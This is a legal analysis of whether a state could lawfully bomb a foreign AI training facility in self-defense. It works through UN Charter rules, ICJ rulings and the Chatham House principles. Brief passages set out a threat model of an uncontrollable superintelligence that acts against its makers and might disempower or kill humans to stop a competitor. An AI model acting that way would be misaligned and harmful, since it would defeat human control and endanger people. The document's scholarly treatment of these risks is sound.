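# Necessity and Proportionality Limits on Self-Defense Strikes Against AI Projects

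## The legal question and the threats it concerns

International law requires a state's use of force in self-defense to be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if no practical alternative is likely to end or avert the attack. It is proportionate only if the total force does not exceed what averting the attack requires and the damage is not excessive compared with the harm expected from the attack. Since 2023, several writers on AI have proposed or warned of military strikes on computing facilities in other countries to stop anyone there from building a dangerous AI system. Such a strike would have to meet both requirements.

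Suppose State A learns that a company in State B is weeks from completing a training run, the long computation in which an AI system acquires its abilities. State A's experts think the run could produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and that its makers could not stop from acting against their will. The two states are at peace, and State B, the host state, has threatened nobody. State A knows where the data center is, has missiles that can reach it, and is considering whether to destroy it.

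### What the missiles would hit

Only part of a frontier AI project, one working at the edge of what AI can do, is physical. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) trace progress in AI to large numbers of specialized chips and to better algorithms, the methods and software that turn computation into ability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. A leading project needs thousands of chips, and in 2025 sixteen H100s, a common type, cost about $500,000. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that is small by current standards, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train.

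The chips need a great deal of electricity. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to sites of several gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The clusters are also expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on them by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP.

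Training produces a set of model weights, hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The weights are stored in a file that staff can copy to another site. The algorithms are written in code and known to researchers, who leave the site at night.

The data center is the part of the project that State A can most easily find and damage, but it is not necessarily the most important part. The Brookings paper *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Still, the largest ones get some protection from their location. According to the Modern War Institute analysis, most American and Chinese facilities will be inside the two countries' own borders, where only a very aggressive attacker would target them.

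### Who has raised the idea of force

The best-known proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and cap the computing power that anyone, including militaries, may use for training. The cap would fall as algorithms improved, and multinational agreements would keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, he argued, governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a shooting war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce the moratorium.

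Critics read this as a call for nuclear war. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that the article had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He said it meant that governments should be willing to destroy a data center that might kill everyone on Earth, even if the host country has nuclear weapons. The forum thread *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* preserves his reply.

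In 2025 the idea began to appear in strategy papers and treaty drafts. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses their theory alongside the 2023 airstrike proposal. In MIRI's draft treaty of September 2025, *Article XII* (If Anyone Builds It) bases pre-emptive action on the right of self-defense.

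By August 2026, a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was asking how the United States might act against a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at human level on a wide variety of tasks. In its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official under President Obama, recommends that policymakers run a scenario exercise on when Washington might step in and by what means. A week later, Wilkins (2026) reported the idea more bluntly in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. That headline goes well beyond the recommendation in Stokes's summary, which is to rehearse a decision. But Wilkins does quote Stokes on sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and as saying that conventional munitions can destroy data centers.

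State A could be the United States or one of its adversaries. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if America's adversaries come to see its AI development as a severe enough threat, the risk that they take "extreme preventive action" against the United States may rise. The law of self-defense is the same for every state, so a reading that allowed the United States to bomb a data center in China would also allow China to bomb one in Texas.

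### Hostile use and loss of control

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post presenting the MAIM theory of deterring artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes two different threats from a foreign AI project. A state racing for advantage may inadvertently lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or it may keep control and threaten the survival of its peers. In either case, according to the post, rivals may turn to sabotage. The difference between the threats matters a good deal in law, though it hardly matters to a strategist, since one strike would address both.

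Hostile use involves an attacker. State B's government would direct the finished system against State A, for example through new weapons or cyberattacks, or by using a military lead to dictate terms. State A would need evidence about State B's intentions, much as it would if State B were building a nuclear weapon. It would also need some reason to think the system would work as a weapon. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the state that had it would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a tolerable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

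Loss of control does not require a hostile plan. Scher and colleagues attribute the risk to how AI systems are made. An automated process sets the weights, instead of engineers writing the behavior line by line. No one can say with certainty how the resulting system would act in situations unlike its training, and no one can directly give it a chosen goal. If such a system became capable enough to disempower humanity, people might die because it acted to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of whatever it was pursuing. Scher and colleagues rank this threat above misuse and war between states because humanity could probably survive those.

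Unlike a government planning an attack, a State B facing loss of control has every reason to stop the run itself if it believes State A's experts, because its own people would be among the victims. The evidence also differs, because it is a technical forecast about a machine that does not exist yet.

The case of State A and State B above is one of loss of control. It would instead be a case of hostile use if State B's armed forces were waiting to use the finished system against State A.

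### The Charter rules

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions: consent by the affected state, authorization by the Security Council, and self-defense under Article 51.

State B has not consented to a strike. A country that had stayed out of Yudkowsky's agreement would not have consented either, since a treaty does not bind states that never joined it. The Security Council could authorize a strike, but the United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, each hold a veto. A state would therefore have to rely almost entirely on self-defense to justify a strike.

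Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Lawyers have argued for decades over the word "occurs". *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, names Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among those who hold that the right does not exist until an attack has taken place. They rely on the plain words of the article, but they are also reluctant to replace a clear rule with a vague one and fear that states would stop taking threats to the Security Council.

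Other lawyers accept anticipatory self-defense, which is force used to avert an imminent armed attack that has not yet begun. They cite a precedent older than the Charter, the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. British forces crossed into New York State and destroyed it in December 1837. In letters that ran until 1842, the British and American governments agreed that such an act requires a necessity of self-defense "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force used must be limited by that necessity.

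All of this belongs to *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may resort to force. A separate body of law, *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs how a state may use force once fighting has begun. A strike must satisfy both, so a state entitled to defend itself can still break the law by choosing an unlawful target.

On March 1, 2026, according to Brookings, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, and Iran's state media claimed that the one in Bahrain had been supporting American military and intelligence operations. *Jus ad bellum* governs whether Iran could lawfully use force that day. A separate body of law, *jus in bello*, governs whether a commercial data center with some military customers is a lawful target. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, on the dominant view, the entire facility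 can become a military objective once it makes an effective contribution to military action.

The word "proportionality" often causes confusion because the two bodies of law use it differently. In *jus in bello*, it requires comparing the civilian harm expected from a particular attack with that attack's military advantage. In *jus ad bellum*, it limits the defensive force as a whole. From here on, "proportionality" means the *jus ad bellum* limit unless otherwise stated.

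### The Chatham House principles

Article 51 of the UN Charter mentions neither necessity nor proportionality. Lawyers often turn to Wilmshurst (2005), *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, for a short modern statement of what both require. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, published it in October 2005, when governments were arguing over whether terrorism and weapons of mass destruction called for new rules. A UN summit the month before had declared the Charter sufficient to address the full range of threats, but had not settled when a state may defend itself.

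Organizers sent a questionnaire to a small group of lawyers and international relations scholars in Britain, who then met at Chatham House to discuss a paper based on the answers. After the meeting, the institute's International Law Programme drew up seven principles with commentary. Thirteen participants are listed, including Elizabeth Wilmshurst, and ten of them are lawyers. Among them were Sir Michael Wood, then Legal Adviser to the British Foreign Office, and Sir Franklin Berman, who had previously held that post.

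The Chatham House principles are not law. No state adopted them, and expert writing of this kind can help a court determine what the law is but cannot create it. Chatham House expresses no opinions of its own. Wilmshurst warns that the principles do not necessarily represent the views of every participant, calls the field "politically and legally contentious", and invites comments. A law journal reprinted them in 2006 as *The Chatham House Principles of International Law on the Use of Force*, which gave them a wider readership but did not change their legal status.

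The principles openly depart from the International Court of Justice's position on at least one point. Some of the Court's statements suggest that a minor use of force is not an armed attack, but the principles treat any use of armed force as one. Christopher Greenwood, one of the participants, thought the Court's threshold made no sense, but in his answer to the questionnaire he conceded with regret that the world seemed to be stuck with it. State A would be unwise to base its case on the principles where they differ from the Court's judgments.

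The Chatham House Principles take a middle position on timing. Wilmshurst describes anticipatory self-defense as widely, though not universally, accepted, and notes that the International Court of Justice has left the question open. Under the Principles, an attack is imminent if further delay would leave the threatened state unable to defend itself effectively. This depends on the gravity of the threat as well as how soon the attack is expected. Preventive force against a threat that is not yet imminent has no basis in law.

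The principles give less support to a strike based on the fear of losing control of an AI. They define an armed attack as an intentional intervention against another state, and they require the attacker to have both the intention and the capability to attack. A hostile State B could meet that definition, but a company that hopes to keep its system under control does not intend to attack anyone. State A might reply that the AI itself would be the attacker, since the principles allow self-defense against non-state actors and treat the source of an attack as irrelevant to that right. However, the principles were written in 2005 with terrorist groups in mind, and applying them to a machine that nobody has finished building would stretch the text a long way. Economic domination would not count as an armed attack either, because the principles exclude purely economic damage, even when a computer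 virus causes it.

Lawyers dispute whether AI development could ever be an armed attack, let alone an imminent one. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, find it "extremely unlikely" that China's work on AI meets the threshold, while the If Anyone Builds It treaty holds that self-defense may require action before a superintelligence exists. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) sees a deeper gap in international law, which leaves the peacetime development of disruptive military technology largely to its developers' discretion.

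This report assumes from here on that State A wins both arguments, so that necessity and proportionality can be tested alone. The assumption does concede part of the necessity question, because Wilmshurst treats imminence as an aspect of necessity. If the threat is imminent, State A cannot wait, but that does not establish that it must bomb the data center.

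## How the International Court of Justice applies necessity and proportionality

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states and advises the UN on legal questions. Five of its rulings between 1986 and 2005 bear on necessity and proportionality, and no government that claimed self-defense in those cases succeeded. Most failed at an earlier stage, because the judges were not satisfied that the other state had carried out an armed attack. Much of what the Court has written about the two tests therefore gives a second reason for a result it had already reached. State A's lawyers could argue that such passages carry less weight, but would find them hard to ignore because the judges keep quoting them in later rulings.

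### Nicaragua v. United States (1986)

In the early 1980s the United States trained and armed the contras, a rebel force fighting the government of Nicaragua. It also mined Nicaraguan ports in early 1984 and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. The US government called this collective self-defense, meaning the defense of another state under attack. It mainly complained that Nicaragua had been sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador.

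The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction on a condition that kept the judges from applying the UN Charter itself. They had to decide under customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and regard as binding. In paragraph 176, the ICJ found that customary law requires both necessity and proportionality, under a well-established rule that allows only measures "proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it". The Court noted in paragraph 194 that both governments accepted this rule.

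The American claim failed because, in the Court's view, giving weapons to another state's rebels is not an armed attack. The judges still tested the American measures, in paragraph 237, and found them unnecessary on the dates alone. The Salvadoran rebels' major offensive had failed completely in January 1981. The United States began its measures against Nicaragua that December, or in March at the earliest, after El Salvador's government had already overcome the main danger without them.

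The judges thought that mining ports and attacking oil installations could not have been proportionate to Nicaragua's aid to the Salvadoran rebels, even though the exact scale of that aid was uncertain. They did not decide whether US support for the contras might have been proportionate. They added that the United States had continued its campaign long after anyone could reasonably suppose that Nicaragua was still attacking.

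The case also depended on a 1956 friendship treaty, which let either country take measures "necessary to protect" its essential security interests. In paragraph 222 the Court contrasted this with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a state take action it "considers necessary". The 1956 treaty lacked that wording, so the judges could decide for themselves what was necessary. In paragraph 224 the Court said a measure had to be more than useful to qualify.

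The United States also complained that Nicaragua's military buildup was excessive and proved aggressive intent. The judges refused to examine this complaint, holding in paragraph 269 that no rule limits a state's armaments except rules that state has accepted. The same reasoning seems to apply to computing clusters, which are not even weapons. State A could cite the size of State B's cluster as evidence of what State B can do, but the size would not in itself be unlawful.

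### The nuclear weapons opinion (1996)

The UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered with an advisory opinion, which is not binding. The judges wrote in general terms because they had no particular war or attack to consider.

The ICJ (1996) confirmed that necessity and proportionality govern self-defense under Article 51 "whatever the means of force employed" (para. 41). It accepted that proportionality may not, on its own, rule out nuclear weapons in all circumstances (para. 42). Some governments had argued that it always does, because a nuclear exchange would be very likely to escalate. The court declined to quantify that risk but told states to consider it when judging whether a nuclear response would be proportionate (para. 43). States must also consider environmental damage when assessing both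 necessity and proportionality (para. 30).

State A's missiles would carry conventional warheads, so paragraph 43 does not cover them directly. But the judges were concerned with what the first use of force might lead to, and a conventional strike on a nuclear-armed host state could also lead to serious escalation. It would be odd to count that danger when a state fires a nuclear weapon but ignore it when its conventional strike provokes another state into firing one.

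Under paragraph 47 of the opinion, if using force in a given case would be illegal, so is threatening to use it. The judges gave the example of a state that threatens force to make another follow, or not follow, certain political or economic paths. Paragraph 48 applies the same rule to deterrence, so a threat of defensive force is unlawful if carrying it out would necessarily violate necessity or proportionality. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction so far as that proposal relies on a declared readiness to bomb data centers, because a government could break the law just by announcing such a policy.

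State A would probably prefer to quote the end of the opinion. In paragraph 96, the judges recognized every state's right to survival. In paragraph 97, they said they could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in self-defense when its very survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this point, and President Bedjaoui broke the tie. The seven who voted against it did not all object for the same reason, since three of them had also voted against the finding that no universal ban on nuclear weapons exists.

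Paragraph 96 gives State A limited help, even though an uncontrollable superintelligence might well threaten its survival. The judges left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in one extreme situation, but they did not suspend the tests of necessity and proportionality for a state in mortal danger. They agreed unanimously that nuclear force is unlawful if it fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51. State A does not need an exception for its weapon, because nobody disputes that a state may use conventional missiles in lawful self-defense. It still has to pass both tests, and paragraph 96 supports it there only on the point that survival is a weighty thing to defend.

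### Oil Platforms (2003)

During the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy escorted American-flagged merchant ships through the Persian Gulf. On October 16, 1987, a missile struck the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, four American destroyers approached Reshadat, an Iranian offshore oil complex. Their crews warned the Iranians on board by radio, shelled one platform, blew up what was left of it, and then wrecked a second.

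On April 14, 1988, the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine that injured ten sailors. Four days later American forces attacked two more complexes, Salman and Nasr. The raids were part of Operation Praying Mantis, in which the Americans also destroyed two Iranian frigates and a number of other vessels and aircraft.

The facts of *Oil Platforms* resemble a strike on a data center more closely than those of any other case before the Court. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018) explains that the National Iranian Oil Company owned the platforms and ran them commercially. The United States argued that Iran also used them to gather intelligence on passing ships, relay military messages and launch attacks by helicopter and small boat. Iran admitted that the Reshadat platform had a few military personnel and some equipment, but insisted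 they were there only for defense.

Iran sued under a 1955 treaty with a security clause much like the one in the Nicaragua case. The United States asked for "a measure of discretion", arguing that it had considered the attacks necessary in good faith. In paragraph 73, the ICJ found that it did not have to decide whether the treaty allowed this discretion, because the law of self-defense leaves no room for it. The judges wrote that the requirement that defensive measures be necessary is "strict and objective".

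The judges had already found too little evidence that Iran had fired the missile or laid the mine, and they were not convinced that the platforms had played much of a military role. In paragraph 76 they assumed that role for the sake of argument and still found the attacks unnecessary. The United States had said that diplomacy could not stop the Iranian attacks and that force was the only option left. Yet it had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on ships, and there was no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms. To the judges, this suggested that the United States had not seen attacking the platforms as necessary. They also noted that American forces had attacked the second Reshadat platform as a "target of opportunity" that nobody had previously identified as an appropriate military target.

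The judges assessed the proportionality of the two attacks separately. In paragraph 77, they wrote that the 1987 raid might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary response to an armed attack by Iran. It was still unlawful, because even a modest use of force must be necessary. For the 1988 raids, they refused to assess the destruction of the platforms in isolation. The rest of Operation Praying Mantis was not part of Iran's complaint, but they said they could not ignore its scale. The United States was responding to the mining of one warship, which was severely damaged but not sunk. Nobody was killed, and there was no proof of who had laid the mine. The judges found that neither the whole operation nor the attack on the platforms was a proportionate response.

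### Congo v. Uganda (2005) and the Wall opinion (2004)

For a time, the Democratic Republic of the Congo let Ugandan troops into its eastern border region to fight rebels who were raiding Uganda. Congo withdrew its consent no later than August 8, 1998, but the troops stayed and advanced deep into the country. Uganda claimed that it was acting in self-defense from September 11, 1998, until July 1999.

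The ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) reproduces the Ugandan High Command's statement of its five aims. These included keeping Sudan from using Congolese territory to destabilize Uganda, protecting Uganda from the effects of a political vacuum, and guarding against "irresponsible threats of invasion". In paragraph 143 the judges called these security needs "essentially preventative". Only one of the five aims responded to anything that had already happened. The judges had already found in paragraph 119 that such objectives did not fit the concept of self-defense.

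Uganda lost because it could not show that the Congolese government was responsible for the rebels' raids. In paragraph 147, the judges said they therefore had no need to apply the two tests. They added that taking airports and towns many hundreds of kilometers from Uganda's border did not seem proportionate to a series of cross-border raids, or necessary to stop them. Although this remark did not decide the case, it suggests that judges will look at how far defensive force reaches beyond the source of the attack. Compared with Uganda's campaign, a missile strike on one data center would look restrained, but a campaign against every large cluster, chip plant and power station in State B would not.

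The ICJ's 2004 advisory opinion *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT* contributes less, because the judges never considered necessity and proportionality in self-defense. Israel had invoked Article 51 to defend the barrier it was building in the Occupied Palestinian Territory. In paragraph 139, the judges replied that the article was not relevant, because Israel did not blame a foreign state for the attacks and the threat came from territory that Israel itself controlled.

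The judges did consider a separate plea, called a state of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. In paragraph 140 they repeated that a state is not the sole judge of whether it meets these conditions. They were not convinced that building the barrier along the chosen route was Israel's only means of protection. They acknowledged in paragraph 141 that Israel faced deadly attacks, but this did not help its case because their doubt was about the particular measure. The plea is different from self-defense, but the judges had been just as specific about the platforms in 2003.

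### How much judgment a government gets

One objection to the "strict and objective" standard is that judges who allow no margin of judgment may condemn a government that acted honestly and sensibly on what it knew. A government under threat has to decide within days or hours, on incomplete intelligence, whereas the judges in *Oil Platforms* ruled sixteen years after the first attack, with expert reports from both sides. The United States argued for discretion for this reason. The objection would matter even more to State A, which would be relying on a forecast about an unfinished machine.

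The usual reply, as a passage quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE puts it, is that the state invoking self-defense must make the initial decision, but an impartial body should have the final say on whether it acted legally. Otherwise a government would be judging its own case. Emmanuel Roucounas took a similar view in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law* (2007), a report on self-defense for the Institut de Droit International. He found that very few people still think the weaknesses of the Charter system give states a "rather boundless margin" of subjective judgment. But few critics would ask for a boundless margin, and the United States had asked only for a measure of discretion.

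The judges relied very little on hindsight when they applied the necessity test in these rulings. In December 1981, the United States could have known that the offensive in El Salvador had failed eleven months earlier. In October 1987, it knew whether it had complained to Iran about the oil platforms and whether the second platform it attacked had been on its target list. A government could have avoided these failings with the information it had at the time.

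The objection therefore has more force against the Court's wording than against its results. Paragraph 73 does not specify whether "objective" refers to the facts as they turned out or to what a reasonable government would have concluded at the time. State A should argue for the second reading, which these rulings do not exclude. It would still have to convince the judges that its evidence was good enough, and in 2003 the Court found satellite images, expert reports and matching serial numbers on mines insufficient to prove alleged past attacks by Iran.

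Other critics object to the Court's choice of issues. In *Oil Platforms*, Iran could win only by showing that the United States had breached the treaty's guarantee of freedom of commerce. The judges rejected that claim, so they could arguably have decided the case without discussing self-defense. The *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* disputes their reasons for taking up self-defense first. *The Oil Platforms Case*, an article on the judgment, concludes that the Court should not have handled the case as it did and that it treated the law of self-defense inadequately.

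In his *Dissenting Opinion*, Judge Elaraby wanted the Court to say more about the use of force. He regarded the American attacks as armed reprisals. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) confirms that force used in retaliation is illegal, whatever the provocation.

One of the Court's own judges also criticized the Wall opinion. Judge Buergenthal, whom JUSTICE quotes, thought that the Court should have examined the facts bearing on necessity and proportionality, and that its "formalistic approach" had let it avoid the issues at the heart of the case. Both complaints point to the Court's failure to explain the two tests in detail. Despite several chances to do so, the judges have mostly explained why a particular government failed them.

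*Present Problems of the Use of Armed Force in International Law* is a short resolution that the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, adopted in Santiago in October 2007. Under paragraph 3, a state may defend itself against an actual or "manifestly imminent" armed attack, but only if it has "no lawful alternative in practice". The words "in practice" suggest that an alternative that exists only in theory would not bar State A from acting in self-defense.

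Under paragraph 6 of the resolution, however, preventive self-defense has no legal basis, as under the Chatham House principles. Under paragraph 7, only the Security Council may authorize force in response to the mere threat of an armed attack. The resolution binds no state, but it goes further than the Court has by expressly accepting self-defense against some attacks that have not yet begun.

### What a court would ask State A

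Judges who followed these rulings would probably want answers to five questions about a strike on State B's data center.

1. **Was the danger still there when State A struck?** If State B had already halted the training run, or its own regulators had stepped in, State A would be in the position of the United States in December 1981.
2. **Had State A complained to State B about this data center?** General protests about an AI race would not be enough if the judges reasoned as they did about the platforms. State A would need to show that it had named the site and the activity it objected to.
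3. **Why did State A choose this target?** It would need evidence connecting the building to the dangerous run, and it would need to have made that connection before the attack. A second data center that its pilots bombed because they happened to be nearby would be hard to defend.
4. **How large was the whole operation?** State A could not ask the judges to consider only the missiles that hit the data center. Any strikes on air defenses, airfields or the power grid would count too, and the risk of escalation probably would as well.
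5. **What was State A trying to achieve?** The judges might read its internal planning papers, as they read Uganda's. A paper about stopping an attack would help, while one about preserving a technological lead would do serious damage. They would also check whether State A had reported the strike to the Security Council immediately, as Article 51 requires. In the Nicaragua case they treated the lack of a report as a sign that Washington did not really believe it was acting in self-defense.

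None of the cases concerned a purely anticipatory strike. In *Nicaragua* and *Congo v. Uganda*, the judges noted that the parties had relied only on attacks that had already occurred, and expressly gave no view on force against an imminent attack. In *Oil Platforms*, they could compare the American response with the damage already done to a tanker and a warship. If State A struck before the training run had finished, the judges would have to compare the damage to the data center with harm that was only predicted.

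## Necessity as a test of last resort

Principle 3 of the Chatham House principles comes closer than the rulings of the International Court of Justice to defining necessity in a way that a government could apply before it acts. It rules out force if the state has a "practical alternative" that is "likely to be effective". Most disputes about last resort are over whether an alternative is practical and likely to be effective.

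### What counts as an alternative

In the commentary, Wilmshurst mainly has non-military alternatives in mind. But the principle compares the alternative with "the proposed use of force", so a smaller attack can also be an alternative to a larger one. Vaughan Lowe, then a professor of international law at Oxford, likewise thought in his answer to the Chatham House questionnaire that a state must show that milder or more limited force would not reduce the danger to a tolerable level. If State A could stop the training run by cutting the data center's power, it would struggle to justify destroying the whole building.

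Whether an alternative is practical depends on the state considering it. Wilmshurst considers a threatened state's weapons and its realistic chances of getting results without them. A government whose companies supply State B's chips has options that a small state on another continent lacks, so the same strike could be necessary for the small state but not for the supplier.

Lawyers differ on whether a state must try peaceful means before using force. According to the commentary, a state must have exhausted all peaceful means or have none available, which allows either answer. Nicholas Wheeler, one of the participants, wrote of exhausting them, while Sir Michael Wood required only that they be unavailable. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) takes the less demanding view that a state may skip measures it could reasonably expect to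 fail.

This seems right, since hopeless negotiations would use up time without protecting anyone. However, State A would have to prove its prediction that negotiations would fail. A rejected approach to State B would be much better evidence than State A's own opinion that State B would have rejected one, and in *Oil Platforms* it counted against the United States that it had never complained about the platforms. Roscini cites an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that peaceful means are inadequate once an attack is under way, but State A cannot rely on it because it has not yet been attacked.

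There is less agreement on how well an alternative must work. Roberto Ago, who reported on state responsibility for the UN's International Law Commission, wrote that a state has no excuse for force if it could have achieved the same result without it. Read strictly, this would let State A dismiss any measure less certain to work than a missile strike. Lowe asked only that the alternative be likely to work reasonably well. Wilmshurst uses two standards, because it refers to alternatives that are likely to be effective, but the commentary also mentions non-forcible measures with "a reasonable chance" of success. A measure with a one-in-three chance of stopping the run fails the first standard, but many people would say it meets the second.

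The two standards can be reconciled if the choice between them depends on how much time State A has. If State A can try an alternative to force and still strike if it fails, a reasonable chance of success should be enough to require the attempt. If the attempt would use up all the remaining time, State A should have to try the alternative only if it will probably work.

Some measures would lower the risk without removing it. Suppose State A's experts estimate a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Inspections that cut it to 1 percent would surely count as effective, and inspections that cut it to 15 percent would not. No lawyer has drawn a line between these figures, and Lowe's idea of a tolerable level does not settle who decides what is tolerable. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, considers force necessary only where the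 alternatives are insufficient "on their own". State A should not take this to mean that it can reject them one at a time. If inspections and a limit on computing power would each fail alone but succeed together, State A still has an alternative to force.

A measure can also defeat the case for force by delaying the danger. If State B agreed to postpone the run for a year, the eventual risk might be just as high, but State A would have a year to look for other solutions and could hardly claim that it had to strike now.

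### Measures short of force that are themselves illegal

Some alternatives would also break international law. State A might be able to enter the data center's network and halt the run without damaging anything, but the intrusion could still violate State B's sovereignty. The Institut de Droit International's 2007 resolution allows self-defense where there is no *lawful* alternative in practice. Read literally, that condition could permit a missile strike while forbidding the intrusion that would have made it unnecessary.

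Russell Buchan argues in *Non-Forcible Measures and the Law of Self-Defence* (2023) that self-defense justifies any measure necessary to repel an armed attack, whether or not it involves force. On this view, a state under attack could impose sanctions that breach a trade treaty or carry out a cyber operation that would otherwise be unlawful. He warns that limiting self-defense to the use of force pushes states toward escalation when milder measures would have worked.

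Most international lawyers disagree with Buchan. In a separate opinion in the Wall case, Judge Higgins doubted that non-forcible measures fall within Article 51 at all. The usual view is that self-defense is an exception to the ban on force, so it doesn't apply when a state responds to an attack without force. That state must instead rely on countermeasures, a doctrine for making a wrongdoer comply with the law. Buchan thinks the conditions for countermeasures are too restrictive for a state that is trying to protect itself.

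He points out that Article 51 does not limit self-defense to force, and that a right to use force should include the right to do something less. He also notes that when Britain and the United States argued over the *Caroline*, international law had no general ban on force, so they discussed self-defense as an excuse for violating territory. He adds that in 1982, some states justified economic sanctions on Argentina as collective self-defense of Britain. The sanctions are better evidence than the *Caroline* because those states were acting under the Charter.

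Buchan's theory would widen the right of self-defense but make it harder for State A to justify a bombing, because State A would have to rule out every additional measure that the theory made lawful. Even judges who rejected the theory might be reluctant to accept that State A had to kill technicians because a bloodless intrusion would have been illegal.

### How lawyers divide up the test

In his questionnaire answer, Lowe divides necessity into four questions: how much force a state may use, when it may use it, whether this particular state needs to act, and against whom it may use force. He thought a state should keep asking the first question for as long as it is fighting. If State A's first salvo stopped the run, State A would need a new justification for a second.

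O'Meara's *Necessity and Proportionality and the Right of Self-Defence in International Law* distinguishes general necessity, which concerns whether the situation requires military force at all, from specific necessity, which concerns where the state must direct that force. Without general necessity, any force would be unlawful, regardless of its target or amount.

Lowe's questions about when force may be used and by whom fall under general necessity, and his question about whom it may be used against falls under specific necessity. His question about how much force may be used overlaps with proportionality. Separating general from specific necessity helps because a government can meet one requirement and fail the other. State A might prove that only force could stop the training run and still break the law by bombing a data center that had nothing to do with it.

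Daniel Bethlehem, another participant, proposed three conditions in 2005. The state must have good grounds to believe it faces grave danger. Force must be its only option, or the only one that a careful assessment suggests would work. Waiting must considerably increase the danger.

State A would find the condition about waiting easier to meet than the Chatham House test of imminence, because it would have to show only that delay would markedly raise the risk, not that delay would leave it defenseless. The danger from an AI project could rise steadily for years as its owners add chips and more people learn the algorithms. If every such increase justified force, State A could strike at almost any time.

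### The last chance to act

The idea of a last chance to act draws on both necessity and imminence. A state should not use force while something else might work, but it need not wait until even force would fail. Wilmshurst leaves open whether imminence is a separate requirement or just part of necessity. Sir Franklin Berman raised the same doubt in his answer, though he saw some value in keeping the word "imminence" as a reminder that such force is exceptional.

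In the best-known version of the test, set out by the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt, a state may strike first if the other side has the capability to attack, has decided to attack, and will soon be beyond the reach of any effective defense. Kevin Jon Heller criticizes the test in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counts at most four states in favor of it: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, who have repeatedly opposed any widening of Article 51.

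The count shows that the test is not settled law, but it would also defeat more than the view Heller criticizes. Heller says the Non-Aligned position is that an attack must already be in progress, which would rule out even the anticipatory self-defense that the Chatham House principles accept. He leaves open whether customary law allows force against attacks that are close in time.

Heller's stronger objection is that the conditions can be loosened. In 2022 Schmitt required an existing capability to attack, but in 2025, writing about Iran's nuclear program, he thought it reasonable to include a capability that a state was likely to acquire in the near term. Heller asks how soon and how likely the acquisition must be. State A would need the looser version, because State B has no superintelligence yet. Even then, in a case of loss of control, nobody in State B has decided to attack.

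Bethlehem, by then a former Legal Adviser to the British Foreign Office, returned to the subject with a set of principles on attacks by non-state groups. Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, treats imminence as a judgment on all the circumstances. A state should ask:

- what kind of threat it faces, and how soon the blow could fall;
- how likely the other side is to attack;
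- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- how large the attack would probably be, and how much damage it would do;
- whether it will probably get another chance to defend itself effectively with less collateral harm.

Bethlehem designed this list with terrorism in mind, and it gives mixed results for AI. The feared harm could not be larger, but its probability is disputed, and no pattern of earlier attacks precedes a training run. The factor about other opportunities would favor a strike if this were State A's last chance, but would count against one if State A could wait a week and strike when the building was empty.

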